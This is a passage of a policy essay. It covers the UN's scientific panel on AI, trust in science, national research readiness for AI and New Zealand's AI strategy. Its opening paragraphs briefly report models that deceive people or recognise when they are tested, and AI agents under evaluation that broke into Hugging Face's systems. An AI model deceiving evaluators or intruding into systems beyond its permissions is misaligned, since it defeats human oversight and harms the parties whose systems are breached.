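The members produced a preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They released it on 1 July 2026, just before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may get it too late to act. Unlike the ISC's table, the report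 covers models that deceive people or recognise when someone is testing them.

A first brief followed in September, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping the agents did not guarantee that people can reliably control such systems. The next annual report is due to inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

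### Doubts about its independence

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026, Oweke recalled that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more in choosing its experts, while richer countries opposed giving governments any say. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, but four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms.

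Four in 40 is a small share, and a panel without them would know less about a field in which companies hold much of the evidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested letting each working group include up to three experts with industry ties as a compromise. The founding resolution did not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure, which is a more serious weakness that Oweke also describes. Member states decide the rules on conflicts of interest and the review of drafts for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, but the AI panel has to write its own while already publishing.

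The panel is also not fully separate from the UN. It states that its findings need no UN approval and that its secretariat doesn't direct the science. But the UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, a role that Oweke reports governments had been unwilling to give it. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. None of this shows that anyone interfered, and the warnings about loss of control don't read as if industry had pressured the panel.

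Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the neutrality itself. He argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, and that policies based on that definition will leave them out too. He is right about the definition, which describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". But the panel states elsewhere that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, so a careful reader would still know whom to regulate.

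Pouget and colleagues had instead recommended two reports: a slow, broad UN report with governments closely involved, as they are in climate assessments, and a yearly report on advanced AI from a separate body of independent scientists. They feared that a scientist-led process inside the UN would dilute the discussion of risk and still fail to win political support. The UN chose something close to that process, but so far it hasn't diluted the discussion of risk. Political support is harder to judge, because no government had to approve the text and so none has committed itself to the findings.

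### What is left for non-governmental science

The panel does only part of the job that the ISC turned down. It assesses the field regularly, under a UN mandate that the ISC could not have given itself, but it doesn't test or certify particular models. It calls the institutions needed for independent assessments "embryonic" and says that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A second worldwide synthesis from the ISC would add little. The missing work is laboratory testing, which a federation of academies is poorly suited to do.

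In 2023 the International Science Council saw a role for non-governmental scientists in the gap between principles and regulation. That role is still much needed. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. It also found that research on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings. A national academy could commission local studies and turn the panel's general findings into options for its own ministers. Academies could also review the panel's drafts if they were willing to do so within weeks.

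Military AI may be the best subject for track 2 talks, since it is outside the panel's remit. Turekian and Gluckman list autonomous weapons among the problems that governments have handled inadequately. The Antarctic precedent also fits better here, because governments decide which weapons to deploy even when private companies build them. Scientists from rival countries could discuss, for example, how to verify that a person still authorises each strike. Participants would need the trust of their own governments, but fewer such people will be free to attend as those governments tie research more closely to national security.

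## AI in research, trust in science and New Zealand's choices

Academies can advise governments on AI only if people believe what scientists tell them, and AI is changing how scientists write, review and publish their work. Gluckman discussed this in a keynote address in Tokyo, an essay for Frontiers Policy Labs and an article in *Nature*, all in July and August 2026, near the end of his term as president of the ISC. He argues that the public still trusts science, but that scientists will have to change how they work to keep deserving that trust.

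### High trust and an influential minority

In his Tokyo address, *Sustaining the trustworthiness of science* (2026), Gluckman said surveys suggest "no fundamental crisis in trusting science". He cited a 2025 study of nearly 72,000 people across 68 countries, which found that most people in most of those countries trust scientists. *How science can keep public trust in an age of doubt*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, describes that study alongside a January 2026 Pew Research Center finding that 77% of American adults have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest.

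Gluckman had sounded more worried two years earlier. In *Trust in science* (2024), a speech at a workshop in Italy, he said that the group of people who distrust science was "growing, not diminishing in size". He also said that trust in science had declined along with trust in other elite institutions, though it remained higher. He gave no figures over time in either speech. The 2025 study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether the distrustful minority is growing.

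Gluckman thinks this minority influences policy far more than its size suggests, and names climate change, fluoridation and vaccination as examples. Distrust of science can become a way to signal political identity, and politicians then have reasons to encourage it. Many other people reject only the findings that clash with their interests or worldview. He also blames some politicians for making people more cynical by claiming to be "following the science" during the pandemic while pursuing a political agenda.

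The examples are familiar, but Gluckman doesn't measure the minority's influence, which would be hard to do. A government that drops a climate policy may be responding to its cost or to industry lobbying. He also says that the effect of disinformation is hard to measure and that much of it probably reinforces what people already believed.

### Why trust may be undeserved

People can trust a fraudster or distrust an honest expert, so a survey showing high trust in science doesn't prove that science deserves that trust. Gluckman believes an institution looks trustworthy partly because outsiders enforce its rules. Airline passengers, for example, rely on independent regulators to check the manufacturer, the pilot and air traffic control, and on investigators to look into any crash.

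Public science has much less of this. Scientists sit on the committees that choose projects, do the research largely without outside oversight, and review one another's papers. They can enter the profession without formal training in ethics or experimental design. Medical research has a long tradition of ethical oversight, but Gluckman finds it much more variable in the social and environmental sciences.

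Much of the damage he describes began before AI. Institutions judge researchers by counting their papers and citations, which rewards them for publishing early and often. Some researchers pay paper mills, which write and publish papers for a fee, or use predatory journals, which skip genuine peer review. Funders and journals are reluctant to support studies that merely confirm an earlier result, so errors can survive for a long time. University press offices exaggerate their researchers' findings, as do some scientists themselves.

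### What AI adds

AI makes it easier to act on those incentives. A researcher can now produce many more grant applications and papers, but each still needs a competent reviewer. Gluckman said in Tokyo that peer review was "in overload" and that the number of AI-generated papers submitted was growing exponentially. On the same day, he wrote in the Policy Labs essay *Modern science* (2026) that AI had led to "an explosion of suspicious papers".

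He gave no numbers for these claims, and they aren't interchangeable. A sound study doesn't become suspicious because a researcher used AI to improve its English. The reliability of the scientific record depends on how many unsound papers get past review, which depends on reviewers as well as authors.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them unsound, and its reviewers catch 90% of the unsound ones, so it publishes ten. If AI triples the unsound papers to 300 and the overworked reviewers catch only 80%, the journal publishes 60 unsound papers, six times as many, although total submissions have risen by only a fifth. But if AI tools helped the reviewers catch 97% of the 300, only nine would get through. Gluckman's mechanism is therefore plausible, but a count of AI-generated submissions wouldn't show how much worse the scientific record has become.

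Gluckman expects AI to enter peer review, though he says nobody has yet demonstrated its value there. At best, he thinks, it may identify novel research and find weaknesses in methods. The ISC's own literature review is less hopeful about novelty. It includes the concern that AI, having learned from existing material, may produce conservative reviews that repeat old biases. A journal could reduce that risk by using AI to check statistics and references while people judge whether an idea is new.

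### The bargain with the public

The *Nature* article concerns what Gluckman calls the social contract, in which the public supports science and in return "science demonstrates its value to society", as he put it in *Science must reinforce its social contract*, Koi Tū's summary of the article. The summary lists "declining trust" among the pressures on this contract, which seems to conflict with the Tokyo address unless the phrase refers to trust in institutions in general.

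In the Policy Labs essay, Gluckman writes that private companies are developing AI in a "rather unconstrained manner outpacing social comfort". He thinks this may test the social contract more than genetic modification did. The worry is that people who dislike what AI does to their jobs or their children will blame science in general and become less willing to fund it.

His own account of distrust gives some reason to doubt this. If people usually reject only the field that threatens their interests, a backlash against AI might not reduce their trust in medicine or geology. They might also distinguish an AI company from a university. The danger is greater where that distinction is blurred, for example when academics work for AI companies or promote their products. Gluckman notes that few journals ask authors to declare interests other than financial ones.

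### Gluckman's remedies

Some of the remedies are for scientists to admit uncertainty when they talk to the public, avoid overstating results, and say so when they speak outside their expertise or disagree with the consensus. They should also accept that people draw on religion, Indigenous knowledge and other systems of thought as well as science. Gluckman wants institutions to train both natural and social scientists in ethics, communication, and the relation between science and policy.

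Other remedies would change the science system itself. Gluckman wants institutions to assess researchers in more meaningful ways than counting publications, and calls this change "fundamental to a trustworthy science system". He also wants new norms for consent and the use of data as AI spreads through every discipline. The ISC and publishers are already working on the most concrete project, which is to agree on criteria for trustworthy journals and award "trust markers" to those that meet them.

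A marker could steer authors and librarians away from journals that don't review papers. But it applies to journals, and a reputable journal can still publish a fabricated paper. Publishers also have a financial interest in the result, and Gluckman lists the financial models of publishing among the causes of the problem. His comparison with aviation suggests that someone independent should check compliance, but he describes scientists' defence of self-regulation as "core to our community" and doesn't propose an outside regulator. There is good reason for caution, because a government that audits research may also want to control its conclusions. Independent spot checks of data, paid for by funders but run independently of them, might avoid both problems.

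### How ready national research systems are

Wealthy universities can pay for training, data checks and computing more easily than poor ones. The International Science Council (ISC)'s Centre for Science Futures has studied how countries are preparing their research systems for AI. When the first edition of its report came out in 2024, Mathieu Denis, who headed the centre, said in an ISC press release that the aim was "making sure that AI works for science". The centre launched the second edition at an online event on 3 April 2025 (Global Young Academy, *ISC online session AI in national research ecosystems*, 2025).

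The International Science Council published the third and final edition, *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI*, in February 2026. David Castle, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, chaired the project, and Gluckman is not an author. The report covers unequal access to AI in much more detail than the Policy Labs essay does.

The work began in September 2023 with a keyword search of the literature, which found more than 1,600 documents. The researchers selected the 180 most relevant and used them to find similar ones. They ended with 317 documents, published between 2018 and 2023, and drew 45 issues from them. Contributors from 26 countries then described their own research systems. The centre looked for small and medium-sized countries, particularly in the global South, but also included China, India and Brazil.

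Local contributors know things that an outsider would miss, but they may also judge their own institutions leniently. Benin's digital ministry, for instance, supplied the chapter on Benin. Twelve of the 26 chapters date from 2024, and only eight are new in the latest edition: Egypt, Fiji, Hungary, Kenya, Namibia, Romania, Rwanda and Singapore. The report is more useful as a guide to recurring problems than as a current ranking.

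Many of the countries have a national AI strategy, but few have worked out what AI means for research. Their strategies rarely cover who counts as an author, when researchers must disclose their use of AI, or how others can reproduce the results. Even India's relatively advanced strategy lacked such requirements. The ISC already knew about this gap, since it had added a row on the integrity of the scientific system to its checklist in 2024.

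Nearly every country has problems with data. Brazil's lack of common standards makes it harder to use AI models in environmental science, and Namibia has no comprehensive data protection law. All the countries report shortages of people who understand both AI and a scientific field. Training more of them may not be enough, because low pay and poor facilities drive skilled researchers abroad.

A lack of computing power is the hardest constraint for poorer countries and small island states. Researchers in Kenya and Rwanda depend on commercial cloud services, and Fiji risks exclusion unless Pacific countries pool their resources. Singapore, by contrast, has committed more than 500 million Singapore dollars to high-performance computing and shared data infrastructure. The recommended response is for governments to invest in domestic or regionally pooled computing and build trusted research clouds.

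In the Policy Labs essay, Gluckman warned that a lack of computing power could make some research harder in small countries and the global South. The effect will depend on the research. A biologist in Fiji needs little more than an internet connection to look up protein structures already predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system. A team that wants to train a large model on Pacific ocean data needs far more computing power, perhaps for months. It could rent that from a foreign company, but the company could raise its prices or withdraw the service halfway through. Pooling computing power with other countries would help, but Romania can rely on European infrastructure partly because the EU is rich, and Fiji has no equally rich bloc to join.

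### New Zealand's science reforms

New Zealand, a small country that buys most of its AI from abroad, is not among the 26. Gluckman has had more direct influence on its research system than on any other. In 2024 the government appointed him to chair separate reviews of the science system and the universities.

In January 2025 ministers announced what the business ministry, MBIE, later described as the most significant reset of the science system in more than 30 years. They planned to reshape the state's research institutes, create a public research organisation for advanced technology such as AI, and set a national policy on who manages intellectual property from universities. Ali Knott, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, wrote in slides titled *NZ's AI Strategy* that the government was enacting the recommendations of the Science System Advisory Group, which carried out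 Gluckman's science review.

The reset is meant to produce economic growth, including more high-tech exports. Hema Sridhar of Koi Tū welcomed its ambition in her foreword to the AI Forum's *New Zealand's AI Productivity Report* (2025) and called for "a step change in productivity growth". A year later Gluckman warned in the Policy Labs essay that developed countries' science policy risked "retreating towards immediate economic and security goals". The warning fits his own country fairly well, although he didn't mention New Zealand and ministers may have used his review selectively.

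### The light-touch AI strategy

New Zealand was the only OECD member without a published AI strategy until July 2025, when MBIE released *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The strategy's main purpose is to persuade businesses to use AI. A 2024 survey had found that 68% of New Zealand's small and medium-sized firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. In Australia, 38% of such firms weren't planning to adopt it.

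The ministry argues that New Zealand can't compete with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars building AI models, and should instead become good at adapting them. It calls its approach to policy "light-touch and principles-based". Existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights apply to AI, and the government will update them when necessary. Separate guidance for businesses is voluntary. The ministry estimated that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, but it used figures from Microsoft, which sells generative AI, so the estimate deserves some scepticism.

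Adapting foreign models is probably the sensible choice for a small country, but it means depending on outside suppliers, which the ISC's report treats as a vulnerability for research. The strategy points scientists to existing grants for AI projects, but it commits no money to computing power for them and sets no standards for disclosing their use of AI. The ISC found the same lack of disclosure standards elsewhere.

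Gluckman doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the strategy. His closest statement, on the government's own use of AI, is in *Moving in parallel*, a Koi Tū commentary he wrote with Lala and Erwin. They write that data and AI can help agencies spot emerging risks, target their help more precisely and reduce paperwork, but argue that governance and public assurance must keep pace with what agencies can now do. In 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, hoped AI would help make up for cutting another 8,700 public service jobs.

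Koi Tū's other work on digital technology is mostly about principles and institutions. In a newsletter, Koi Tū (2024) put Gluckman and Sridhar's ISC guide first among its technology projects. It said its work on AI had informed national and global discussions, but named no law or decision that had changed as a result. In August 2026 Koi Tū announced a book with a chapter in which Gluckman and Sridhar argue that science and technology should be more central to New Zealand's international strategy.

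Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, criticised the AI strategy directly. He summed up its regulatory guidance as "we won't regulate". In *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, he pointed out that the government offered companies no new money and that there were few barriers to remove. He objected that the strategy doesn't mention the Treaty of Waitangi, the founding agreement between Māori and the Crown, and warned that foreign systems may work badly for Māori. He preferred the EU's approach, which bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for risky ones and leaves most alone.

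Lensen also called the strategy "essentially silent" on bias and other harms. That slightly overstates the gap, because the strategy mentions bias, and one of its case studies covers the misuse of Māori cultural knowledge. But it gives no one a new duty to prevent these problems. If a bank's imported AI system wrongly refused loans to Māori customers, they would have to seek a remedy under laws that Parliament wrote for human decisions.

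The ministry and Gluckman both want AI to have a social licence. The ministry writes that the government's signal of support for AI "acts as a catalyst for increased social licence", while Gluckman and his co-authors want agencies to provide assurance as they expand their use of data. Using AI doesn't seem to be enough to reassure New Zealanders. Lensen, Plaut and colleagues report in *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* that nearly eight in ten had used AI tools in the past year, while half of the respondents to a recent survey were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on matters such as privacy and misinformation.

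### After the 2026 election

By August 2026 the debate had turned to whether New Zealand needed an office of AI. Australia had just announced one in its prime minister's department. In The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026), Lensen called a New Zealand equivalent an "obvious" and cheap step. Gehan Gunasekara, a privacy lawyer at the University of Auckland, agreed, and noted that New Zealand had set up its privacy commissioner's office before the rules took effect.

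In September the opposition Labour Party promised an AI office, an online safety regulator and copyright rules to ensure creators are paid, according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026). In *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), the party accused the governing National Party of leaving too many decisions to big technology companies. The Greens wanted an office that would grow into an independent commission, and a ban on fully automated decisions in public services that substantially affect people.

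National stood by the strategy. In an RNZ interview reported in News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, said that it wanted to be among the "fast followers of good practice" and opposed a separate AI office. Gluckman made a relevant point about governments in general in his Tokyo address. He said that AI emerges from private companies so quickly that governments have "little chance" of developing suitable oversight in advance. A small country can't control how American or Chinese companies build their models, but it can decide how its own banks, hospitals and welfare offices use them without waiting for anyone else.

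National and its partners, ACT and New Zealand First, won 65 of the 130 seats in the 7 November election, one short of a majority, according to News Wire's *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin* (2026). They needed the Opportunity Party's support to govern, The Irish Times' *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election* (2026) reported when the final count came in. Coalition talks were still under way on 1 December, and the policies of National's prospective partners contradicted one another in several places, according to Chapman's *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* (2026). The old government remained in office as a caretaker, and the July 2025 strategy remained its policy on AI.
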